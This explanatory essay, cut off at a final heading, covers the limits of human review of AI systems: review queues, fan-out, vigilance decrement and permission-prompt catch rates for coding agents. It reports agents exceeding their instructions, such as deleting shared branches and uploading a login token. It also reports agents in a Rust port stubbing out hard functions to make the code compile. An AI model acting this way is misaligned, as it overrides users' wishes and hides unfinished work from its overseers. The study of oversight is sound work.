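# Human review as a limit on the output of AI systems, and the move from directing to monitoring

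## How human review limits an automated process

In human review of automated work, a person checks what a machine has produced or is about to do. Power stations, factories and airlines have relied on it for decades. It now extends to AI systems that write software, read medical scans, drive cars and run experiments, and their output can grow much faster than the number of people able to check it. When that happens, an organisation can let finished work pile up, check each item less carefully, find more reviewers, or let some work through unchecked. Organisations that choose the last option usually also move their people from directing the system to monitoring it.

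Directing means telling a system what to do step by step, or approving each step before it happens. Monitoring means watching a system that acts without waiting for approval, and stepping in when something looks wrong. The difference is the checkpoint, where a process stops until a person approves, rejects or changes the next step. A coding agent is an AI model that carries out a programming task over many steps, running commands and editing files. It meets a checkpoint if it has to ask before deleting a file, but not if it can delete the file without asking, even if its user is watching closely.

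### Before, during or after

A person can approve each action before it happens. The process then runs no faster than the person can review the actions, and any error they spot is stopped before it does harm.

A person can instead watch the system act and interrupt it if necessary. The system keeps its own pace, and safety depends on whether the watcher notices trouble in time. The time available varies greatly. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper on the control rooms of industrial plants, gives rough figures. Operators can shut a process down by hand if it can safely go unattended for several minutes while they work out what is happening. A failure that unfolds within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge argued that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

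Alternatively, a person can learn of the result afterwards, from a log, a report or a complaint. This doesn't slow the process down. It suits actions that people can undo, such as an edit to a program, but it suits very badly those they can't, such as one that causes a collision.

Most systems mix these kinds of review. The same coding agent might need permission to change a customer database, edit ordinary files while its user watches, and fix spelling in comments that nobody reviews until the following month. People often call all of these arrangements "human in the loop", which makes the phrase nearly useless for working out how fast a process can run or how safe it is. That requires knowing which actions wait for a person.

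### The arithmetic of a checkpoint

Throughput is the number of finished items that leave a process in a given time. Review capacity is the number of items the available people can check in that time, at a given level of care. If people must check every item before it leaves the process, throughput cannot exceed review capacity, however fast the earlier steps are.

A hypothetical software team has six reviewers. Each has two hours a day for reviewing and spends 15 minutes on a code change (a proposed edit to a program), so each can clear eight changes a day and the team can clear 48. The developers submit 30 a day, which leaves the reviewers with time to spare. Then the team adopts coding agents, and submissions triple to 90 a day. The reviewers can still clear only 48, so finished work rises by 60% and the backlog grows by 42 changes a day. After a five-day week, 210 changes are waiting,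 which would take more than four days to review even if everyone stopped submitting.

The team can stop the backlog growing by finding more reviewers. If each reviewer handles eight changes, the team needs twelve reviewers, twice as many as it has now, and the new ones have to know the code well enough to judge the changes.

A team can also shorten each review. If six people each have two hours a day to review 90 changes, they can spend 8 minutes on each change. That may be harmless if the agents submit smaller changes, or if software has already done the dull part of the checking. It may also mean that people have stopped reading to the end. Time per change doesn't show whether reviewers have become faster or more careless, so any figure for review capacity needs to include the level of care it assumes.

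Another option is to let some changes pass without human review. Since 42 of the 90 changes exceed review capacity, at least 47% have to skip it. The usual way to choose them is risk-based routing, in which people review the changes judged risky and the rest pass on automatic checks. The quality of the whole process then depends partly on the sorting rule, because a dangerous change that the rule misclassifies as safe reaches no reviewer. A team can also combine these measures. Nine reviewers at 10 minutes a change would clear 108 a day, so no changes would need to skip review.

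All of these figures are break-even points, and a team that runs at break-even is still in trouble. Changes do not arrive evenly. A quiet morning leaves reviewers idle, and they cannot save up the idle hour to spend on a busy afternoon. The simplest model in queueing theory (one server, random arrivals, random service times, first come first served) gives the size of the effect:

mean time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

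It gives these results for a capacity of 48 changes per eight-hour working day. Time in the system includes both waiting and review.

| Arrivals per day | Share of capacity in use | Mean time in the system | Changes in the system on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 63% | 0.056 days (27 minutes) | 1.7 |
| 40 | 83% | 0.125 days (1 hour) | 5 |
| 44 | 92% | 0.25 days (2 hours) | 11 |
| 46 | 96% | 0.5 days (4 hours) | 23 |
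| 47 | 98% | 1 day | 47 |

Raising arrivals from 30 to 40 changes a day adds about half an hour to the average time a change spends in review, while raising them from 46 to 47 adds four hours. At 48, the formula has no finite answer. The model treats the six reviewers as one very fast reviewer, so it underestimates review time when the load is light. At 40 arrivals it gives 0.125 days, while a version with six separate servers gives about 0.2. The two versions give similar results near capacity, where waiting makes up most of the total time.

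The formula changes the advice about how many changes should skip review. If exactly 47% of the 90 daily changes skip it, just under 48 a day still reach reviewers, and the average change eventually spends more than three days in the system. To bring that average back to one hour, arrivals have to fall to 40 a day, so 50 of the 90, or 56%, must skip review. A team will therefore feel pressure to route work around its reviewers well before they reach capacity, and to route more around them than is needed to stop the backlog growing.

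Review also limits how quickly a single change can be finished. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as far as the remaining parts allow. If a share p of the elapsed time becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Suppose a change takes ten hours, six for writing and four for review. Writing it ten times faster makes the whole about 2.2 times faster. Even if writing took no time, the four hours of review would remain, so faster writing alone can never make the whole more than 2.5 times faster. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has described code review as its bottleneck when writing code became faster.

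If anything, Amdahl's law overestimates the speedup here, because it holds review time fixed at four hours. When changes take less time to write, more of them arrive for review, the queue lengthens, and review takes longer than four hours. In many teams, most of the elapsed review time is spent waiting, and reading may take only 15 minutes of it. Shortening the queue can therefore speed up the process considerably without anyone reading faster.

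### How many machines one person can supervise

When a person monitors a process instead of approving each step, work no longer queues for approval, but the person's attention still limits how much they can oversee. Robotics researchers met this problem before the builders of AI agents did. They estimate the limit with fan-out, the number of robots one person can run effectively at the same time.

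Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built the estimate from two quantities. Neglect tolerance is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time a person must spend on the robot to get it going again. Then:

fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect tolerance) / interaction effort

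An agent that works usefully for 20 minutes after 5 minutes of instruction has a fan-out of 25/5, or five. A car driven by a person has almost no neglect tolerance, so its fan-out is about one. The inverse of fan-out is the share of a person's time that each machine takes up, which is a fifth for the agent.

The formula shows why better autonomy does not always help. Olsen and Goodrich imagined a robot that takes orders written in formal logic and then works alone for a long time. If writing the orders takes hours, the person is worse off than before. They also pointed out that slowing a robot down raises its neglect tolerance, since a slow robot takes longer to hit something.

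The fan-out estimate depends on several assumptions. The task must have room for more machines, because a search for two targets gains nothing from a third robot. The person must be able to remember what each machine was doing. The estimate also assumes that interaction effort stays constant as machines are added, but in practice it rises. Before giving an instruction, the supervisor has to choose a robot, understand its situation and plan what it should do next, and the first two steps get harder as the fleet grows. The two researchers thought that understanding a new situation was probably the biggest cause of an upper limit on fan-out, whatever the robots could do. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, added that the estimate assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator moves from one robot to the next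 in sequence and is not interrupted by false alarms.

Choosing which machine a person should look at deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it is the same task as risk-based routing. A system can show the person each machine in turn, which takes no effort but gives no priority to a machine in trouble. Olsen and Goodrich compared this to a security guard whose screen cycles through the cameras while a quick intruder slips past. A system can also show every machine and let the person choose, which takes effort, or it can compute which machine most needs help. That computation can direct attention to the wrong place if it relies on a poor signal, as when a screen that favours movement shows the guard waving trees in a gale.

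Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested a version of the estimate with simulated robots searching a maze. This version divides activity time (how long a robot makes progress after a command) by interaction time. Paid volunteers working alone often did not try very hard, so the experimenters had them race for cash prizes in groups of eight, each person with 18 robots and 10 targets to find. The three kinds of robot had the same controls. The simplest stopped at any obstacle, another bounced off and kept trying, and the most advanced planned a path around obstacles within its sensor range.

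In a maze with 35% obstacles, people kept an average of 1.46 simple robots, 2.94 bouncing robots or 5.11 planning robots active at once. With 22% obstacles, the average for planning robots was 9.09. The interaction effort per robot was about the same for all three kinds, as expected if the equation is right and the controls were the same. This is only a consistency check, because the experimenters calculated the effort from the other two numbers instead of measuring it directly. The equation fit less well when people kept few robots active. With the fastest simple robots, the average was 0.89, so people could not keep even one active all the time, and the effort per robot rose.

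In the same paper, Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by setting a robot a random goal and timing how long it ran on its own. This consistently overestimated neglect time with people in charge, because users saw dead ends coming and stepped in early. They also did not trust the robots with small difficulties, and gave them shorter errands than they could have managed. For the same reasons, a test of how long an AI agent can work alone probably overstates how many agents one person will supervise. The bias could be larger outside a simulation, where robots crash and people trust them less.

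Fan-out also counts busy machines that are doing the wrong thing, which is its main limitation for safety. Olsen and Goodrich acknowledged that a robot driving quickly into a dead end looks effective until it has to back out. Similarly, a coding agent that is confidently building the wrong thing looks effective until someone reads the code. In the maze, a robot that needed help stopped moving. When a machine in trouble carries on as before, the number of machines a person can keep running is a poor guide to the number whose mistakes that person would catch.

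### What watching does to the watcher

By 1970, the engineer Thomas Sheridan was calling the supervisor's job "supervisory control", as opposed to "active control". According to Olsen and Wood's summary, his work on robots laid out a range from an operator controlling the robot's motors directly to a person only setting high-level goals, with computers handling more of the control in between. Moving along that range is the move from directing to monitoring, and by the time Sheridan described it, psychologists already had reason to worry about the goal-setting end.

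Concern about how well people monitor over long periods dates from the Second World War, when British airmen using radar to search for submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more blips the longer they watched, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. His Clock Test, published in 1948, gave observers a monotonous task. They watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white face in equal steps, one a second, and had to report the rare double steps.

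In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes Mackworth's experiment, in which some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Detection fell markedly after the first 30 minutes and stayed low, but recovered fully after the break. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on the alertness of tank crews, puts the drop at about 10 percent after half an hour, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. Psychologists call this decline in the detection of rare events over time the vigilance decrement. Later work found that it began earlier, and the chapter cites a 1974 review in which at least half of the eventual loss came within the first 15 minutes.

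Mackworth also tried to reverse the decline. In one condition, observers received a telephone message after an hour encouraging them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. In another, a second display showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone and observers were instructed to be on high alert, but this had no effect. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of such research, conclude from Mackworth's work that interruptions, breaks and feedback on performance helped and that urging people to pay attention did not. The telephone call both interrupted the observers and urged them on, so that condition alone cannot show which of the two raised performance. The danger-zone result suggests that telling people how much the job matters does little to help.

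Psychologists still disagree about what declines. A watcher may lose sensitivity, so that a double step no longer looks different from a single one. Or the watcher's criterion may shift, so that the person sees as well as before but wants more evidence before reporting anything. Two papers in 1963 reached opposite conclusions, and Klein and Feltmate trace the disagreement through the following decades. They also raise a third possibility, that the person has stopped looking for a while, which is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) notes that the more recent studies to separate these components found that shifts in criterion and lapses of attention were robust predictors, but loss of sensitivity was not. If that is right, sharper displays will help less than breaks, feedback and some reward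 for speaking up.

The clock experiments most closely resemble a long watch over an AI system that rarely makes mistakes. They are less like code review, where the reviewer has something to do every minute. According to the National Academies chapter, some experiments with complicated displays of 6 to 36 signal sources found little or no decrement over several hours, though the observers still missed many signals. The same chapter reports that the rarer the signals, the smaller the share of them that people detect. So as an AI system makes fewer mistakes, its supervisor will become less likely to notice each one. Whether the total number of missed mistakes rises or falls depends on whether the drop in mistakes outweighs the drop in detection, and the clock experiments can't be used to predict that for any particular system.

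Bainbridge used the vigilance findings as one premise of a broader argument about the work that automation leaves to people. Her paper draws on existing studies and on practice in process plants and cockpits rather than on a new experiment. She observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The result is an arbitrary collection of tasks that designers have given little thought to supporting. The main ones are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

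Taking over from an automatic system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner, overshooting the target and then correcting the overshoot. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up a mental picture of it. Somebody who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time, and probably needs more skill than usual because something unusual has gone wrong. "Ironies of Automation" also raises a concern about the next generation of operators. The first people to monitor an automated plant could draw on their experience of running it by hand, which their successors would lack.

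In her account, people are also poor at monitoring. They cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens, so an alarm is needed to detect problems, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring people to keep a written log does not make them pay attention, since they can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

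Bainbridge's argument bears most directly on AI where she writes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Designers install a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, then ask the operator to confirm that it decides correctly. The operator cannot check such decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve it.

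That is too strong as a general rule. Checking is often easier than doing: someone who could not have found the fault in a program may recognise the repair as soon as a test passes. Her conclusion holds where checking an answer takes as much knowledge as producing it, or where the machine acts faster than anyone can follow. For the second case she suggested a partial solution, which was to make the computer decide by methods and at a pace that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. Doing so gives up some of the throughput gained from automation. She also cited a study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and now had to check the computer too.

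Her other remedies cost money or time. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because one that compensates for a growing fault hides it until nobody can control it. Operators should run the process by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. Since no one can simulate an unknown fault, training should teach general strategies more than set responses. The most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

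People monitoring an automated system can also fail without a long watch. Automation complacency means checking a system too little because it usually works. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and concluded that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Under that pressure, it is sensible to neglect the system that has been reliable. Complacency differs from the vigilance decrement, which appears in people who have only one thing to watch, so shorter shifts would do little to reduce it.

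A person who supervises as many agents as the fan-out estimate allows has no spare time. If five agents each take up a fifth of the supervisor's time, every extra minute spent checking one comes from the other four, and the agent that has given the least trouble is the most likely to go unchecked.

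## How people supervise coding agents as they gain experience

Companies that sell coding agents can see how users divide their attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from both Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, and customers who build agents on its models. The Claude Code data is more complete because Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish, whereas it sees its customers' agents only one action at a time.

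By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 used it in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

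Anthropic explains the combination of fewer approval prompts and more frequent interruptions as a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and seldom needs to interrupt. Without the prompts, interrupting is the main way to stop the agent, so a user who is still watching will do it more often, whereas one who had stopped paying attention would do it less. On this reading, users move from directing to monitoring without any employer or regulator telling them to.

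Anthropic also measured the length of Claude's turns, meaning how long it works before it stops. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It didn't jump when new models came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models were not the only cause. It then fell somewhat from mid-January. The number of users doubled around then, and people were returning from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model shortens a turn without any change in supervision. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed flat, so the growth was limited to a very small share of turns.

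### Other explanations for the same figures

The experienced users are a selected group. Anthropic published its curves on February 18, 2026, and they cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in those five months averaged about five a day. Such people probably differed from casual users from the start, and some may have wanted auto-approval in their first week. Everyone begins with the prompts switched on, so part of the rise in auto-approval may also come from people getting around to changing the setting. Following the same users over time would separate these effects from growing trust. Heavy users do a lot of the work, so the figures still describe how people supervise much of it, but they are weaker evidence that today's beginners will end up working the same way.

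The figures also leave open whether the people who auto-approve are the same people who interrupt. Some arithmetic narrows this down. Suppose that the interruption rate depends only on whether prompts are on (x) or off (y), and that both kinds of session have equally many turns. Then:

0.8x + 0.2y = 5% for new users

0.6x + 0.4y = 9% for experienced users

The missing prompts could explain the whole rise only if users interrupted 21% of auto-approved turns and 1% of the others. That gap is possible but looks too large. Experienced users more likely also interrupt more often at the same setting, either because they watch more closely or because they do harder work.

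Anthropic raises harder work as a possible explanation, and found that people interrupt more as tasks become more complex. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's report on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, sorts sessions by the user's apparent expertise at the task instead of by time on the product. Claude typically took about five actions per instruction from a novice and 12 per instruction from an expert. With the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family held constant, each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41%, compared with 140% in the raw figures. Much of the apparent difference between people therefore comes from the tasks they were doing and the models they were using, and the same could be true of interruptions.

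Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session inside Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This decline is compatible with people becoming quicker to step in as they gain experience, because better models can give them less reason to intervene.

It is also unclear how many interruptions relate to safety. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Smaller groups of users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the requirements. None of these groups consists of people stopping a dangerous action, though some of the corrections may have prevented harm, and about a third of interruptions fall outside these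 groups. The interruption rate is decent evidence that people are watching, since even someone who stops an agent for being slow is looking at the screen. But it doesn't measure the share of faulty or dangerous actions they stop (their catch rate), because that would require a count of the bad actions that nobody interrupted.

Anthropic concludes that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the agent and would benefit from not having such a rule. Its evidence supports the narrower claim that many experienced users stop approving every action when they have the choice. Whether they would catch more problems by continuing to approve each one depends on how carefully they read the prompts.

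People had some involvement in 87% of actions by the customers' agents on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people supervise less on the tasks where errors are probably hardest to spot.

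### What supervisors do instead of approving

In the 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it is finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A typical session had about four instructions, and the agent took around ten actions after each one. Anthropic left out uses where another program starts the agent and nobody is in the conversation. These make up a substantial share of activity, so the figures describe the more closely supervised part.

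Engineers who plan an agent's work still have to check the result. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). They used Claude in 59% of their work on average, yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Some took "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all, and others a light check. They delegated work that was boring, low-stakes or easy to check. One praised Claude for "everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort." In effect, each engineer was informally routing work by risk, within the limits of what they could review. One said their job had shifted by more than 70% from writing new code to reviewing and revising it.

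The survey is dated, since the best models available to these engineers were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The engineers also answered to their employer under their own names. Still, the survey records which work people chose not to delegate to AI when they had to check the results themselves.

OpenAI tried to reduce how much people had to check. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three engineers, later seven, merged roughly 1,500 code changes in five months, producing about a million lines, or some 670 per change. At the team's average of 3.5 changes per engineer per day, each engineer would have had to read more than 2,300 lines a day to review everything. The people who tested the product became the bottleneck, so the engineers gave Codex the means to start the application, operate it through a browser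 and read its logs. They let agents review one another's changes and made human review optional. They also kept few checks that could block a merge, reasoning that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." Lopopolo adds that this would be irresponsible for a team with low output.

The engineers spent their time on the conditions the agents worked under. They set priorities, turned users' complaints into tests that a fix had to pass, and wrote rules that software could enforce, such as which parts of the program might depend on which others. When Codex failed, they asked what tool or instruction it lacked and had Codex add it. Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the code, including bad ones, and for a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote their preferences down as rules and had agents regularly look for violations and fix them. People can review most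 of these fixes in under a minute. The product was an internal beta, and Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody knows how coherent such a program will remain over several years.

Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) report in *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex* that most OpenAI engineers could comfortably manage three to five Codex sessions at once. With more, they forgot which session was doing what and became less productive. This is close to what Olsen and Goodrich expected of people supervising robots.

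OpenAI built Symphony, a system that assigns an agent to every open item on a team's task list and restarts any agent that crashes, while people review the results. On some teams, the number of merged changes rose sixfold in the first three weeks, though this figure comes from selected teams and does not measure how much useful work the changes contained. The engineers could no longer correct an agent partway through, and some results missed the point completely. When that happened, they improved the tests and instructions instead of repairing the result by hand. They kept interactive sessions for ambiguous problems and work that needed strong judgement. For routine tasks, Symphony therefore goes a step beyond monitoring, because people check the work afterwards instead of watching it happen.

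### One engineer and a million lines

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Claude Code depends on it. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, which leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and he had grown tired of the resulting crashes and leaks. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of those mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026, running up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. He puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so he was describing an unreleased version of his employer's product.

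The finished change added just over a million lines. To read them all within the 11 days, working 16 hours a day, Sumner would have needed to get through about 96 lines a minute. He divided the checking like this:

| Part of the work | What Sumner did | What he left to agents and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Translation rules | Spent about three hours discussing them with Claude, then read the written guides | Working out how long each piece of memory stays in use |
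| Translating 1,448 files | Tried the process on three files first, then monitored the output for problems | Writing the code |
| Code review | Checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies, and compared a lot of the code with the original | Two reviews of every line |
| Testing | Confirmed that the tests were really running, and tried commands by hand | Running over a million individual checks and fixing the failures |
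| Merging | Made the decision | Nothing |

The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code passed memory to a library that would still need it later, then freed the memory immediately. The code compiled cleanly, but a reviewing agent pointed out that the library would use the memory after it had been freed.

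Sumner mostly intervened by changing the process. Two minutes into the full run, agents sharing one copy of the code began using commands that set aside or wiped out unfinished work, so he banned those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours. At its peak, the process produced 1,300 lines a minute, and it makes little sense to correct each instance of a mistake separately at that speed.

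The port introduced 19 known regressions, or things that had worked before and no longer did, and the team has fixed them all. In one, the Zig code did some necessary work inside an assertion, a check that ran in every version of the program. Rust's equivalent ran only in the developers' version, so the version that users received skipped the work. In another, the agents left a placeholder value of 64 where the original used 2,048, with a comment marking it as temporary. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit. The placeholder had got through two reviews of every line and a complete test run despite the comment.

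Nineteen regressions is a small number for a million lines, and by Sumner's count the new version fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version. But the nineteen include only the regressions people had found within eight weeks of the merge. The program got heavy use in that time, because Claude Code began shipping with it on June 17. Willison (2026) found the version number of a Bun that had not been officially released in his own copy of Claude Code.

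Few projects suit monitoring this well. The old program defined exactly what the new one had to do, and its tests were written in TypeScript, a different language from either program, so they worked equally well on both. Merged code was not released immediately, which left time to find mistakes before most users encountered them. A team building something new has to decide what correct behaviour is before it can write tests for it.

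### Whether supervisors keep the skills they need

Nearly everything in the middle column of that table required thorough knowledge of Bun, and Sumner had spent a year writing its first version by hand. Anthropic's staff study describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills if they rely on Claude to code. Bainbridge raised the same concern about plant operators.

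Some of the staff Anthropic interviewed had noticed that they were learning less about the systems they worked on. When they tracked down faults themselves, they used to read unrelated documents and code and so learned how the whole system worked, but Claude now took them straight to the problem. One engineer could no longer remember how tools worked when talking to colleagues and had to ask the AI. Another worried less about losing the ability to code independently than about losing the ability to use AI safely on important work. A security engineer called one of Claude's proposals "really smart in the dangerous way", saying that a talented junior might suggest it and only an experienced person would see the flaw. A senior engineer said that someone earlier in their career would have to make a deliberate effort to keep learning. Junior staff were also bringing fewer questions to senior colleagues,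 although one senior colleague thought the juniors were getting better answers and learning faster.

Others disagreed. One said testing ideas more quickly had sped up their learning. One had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code well. Another admitted their skills were fading, but said they no longer needed them and could get them back. One rejected the idea of getting rusty because it assumes programming will someday return to how it was.

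The last two arguments address a worry about writing code better than one about supervising it. A reviewer needs the skill when a bad change arrives, and will not know to relearn it if the change looks fine. The engineer who reported learning faster has a stronger reply, but all of these are people's opinions of their own abilities, and the study did not test anyone's skill before and after.

The session report offers some support for the optimists. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached what Anthropic calls verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else 29%. Expertise in the task made more difference. Across all sessions with a clear goal, novices reached verified success 15% of the time, and users rated intermediate or higher 28–33%. So people who understand the problem may be able to direct an agent well even if they seldom write code. But "verified"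 means there was evidence such as passing tests, saved work or a satisfied user, and a working program with a security hole would qualify. Claude also judged both the expertise and the success from the same transcripts. These figures are better evidence of how well people get an agent to finish a task than of how well they spot the kind of flaw the security engineer described.

A few of the staff do some tasks by hand that they know Claude could handle, to keep their skills from fading. Bainbridge recommended a similar practice for plant operators. It takes time away from supervising, and time is these engineers' scarcest resource.

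## What permission prompts catch, and the software check that replaced them

A permission prompt is the smallest checkpoint in a coding agent's work. The agent shows the user a single command and waits for approval or refusal. A user who reads and understands every command can stop every bad one. In 2026 Anthropic published enough figures to estimate how close real users come to doing so.

Most of the commands worth stopping come from agents that are trying to do their assigned tasks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work, from the shared copy of a program. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. In each case the agent went further than the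 user wanted. Such damage may leave no trace in the finished code, so a reviewer who reads only the code can miss it.

### How often people refuse

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

These approval rates are weak evidence of careless review, because if 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer also approves 97% of them. The rise from 93% could mean that users had become more careless, or that newer models proposed fewer bad commands. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of Claude's plans for whole tasks but only 3% of single actions. This helps a little, because it shows that users will object to things they have read. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a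 folder, so some difference would remain even if people read both with equal care.

Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. About 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off.

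Lack of time explains much of this. Anthropic says developers must make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to the prompts. If an agent produces 200 prompts in a day and a careful user spends 30 seconds on each, answering them takes 100 minutes. Someone running five such agents would spend the whole working day, more than eight hours, answering prompts.

Reading a prompt may also not be enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about how agents handled users' files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information for an informed choice (a few reports belong to both groups). Prompts show the command but not its effect on the files. A short command that runs a script looks routine, but approving it approves everything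 in the script. The reports can't show how often users catch harmful commands, because people have little reason to report a command they refused in time.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about both kinds of checking. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than the others. One possible reason is that heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more prompts, though a survey taken at one time cannot confirm this. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, 251 of them because the person had finished too quickly.

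### The planted commands

Calculating a catch rate from an approval rate requires knowing how many of the commands were dangerous, so Anthropic had a research vendor plant dangerous ones. The vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they understood to be a coding study, in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything harmful.

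The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, Anthropic's software check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the software blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only 6 that the software allowed. By subtraction, both caught 137 of the commands and neither caught 110.

| | Software blocked | Software allowed | Total |
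|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the software would have stopped 943 of these commands, or 89.6%, while the software alone stopped 89.0%. Keeping the person would have stopped six more commands, but it would have meant over a thousand interruptions for these commands, plus all the prompts for harmless ones.

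Letting a tester's approval override a block would have been far worse. Only the 137 commands that both the tester and the software rejected would have stayed blocked, or 13.0%, slightly less than people caught unaided. This assumes the testers would have answered the same way after seeing a warning from the software, when they probably would have looked harder. Still, a process in which "a human and a machine both check it" could stop nine in ten of these commands or about one in eight, depending on whether the human can override a block.

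The table also suggests that people are a poor backup for this check. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the software blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If people's refusals had been unrelated to the software's blocks, people would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the software allowed, instead of 6. Some commands were apparently hard for both people and the software to catch. Anthropic does not say how many different commands the test included. If the vendor reused a small set, one or two difficult commands could account for the whole overlap, and the 89% would be based on far fewer separate tests than 1,053.

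About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more other prompts. The software's rate stayed flat. The drop among testers resembles the vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Unless the vendor assigned the timing at random, the testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start.

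The 17% deserves more attention than the drop, because fatigue from the session cannot explain why five in six people approved a clearly dangerous command near the beginning. They may have already had a habit of clicking through prompts, not understood the command, or not cared what happened to a test environment. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and showing people fewer prompts would address only the habit.

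### A second model in the user's place

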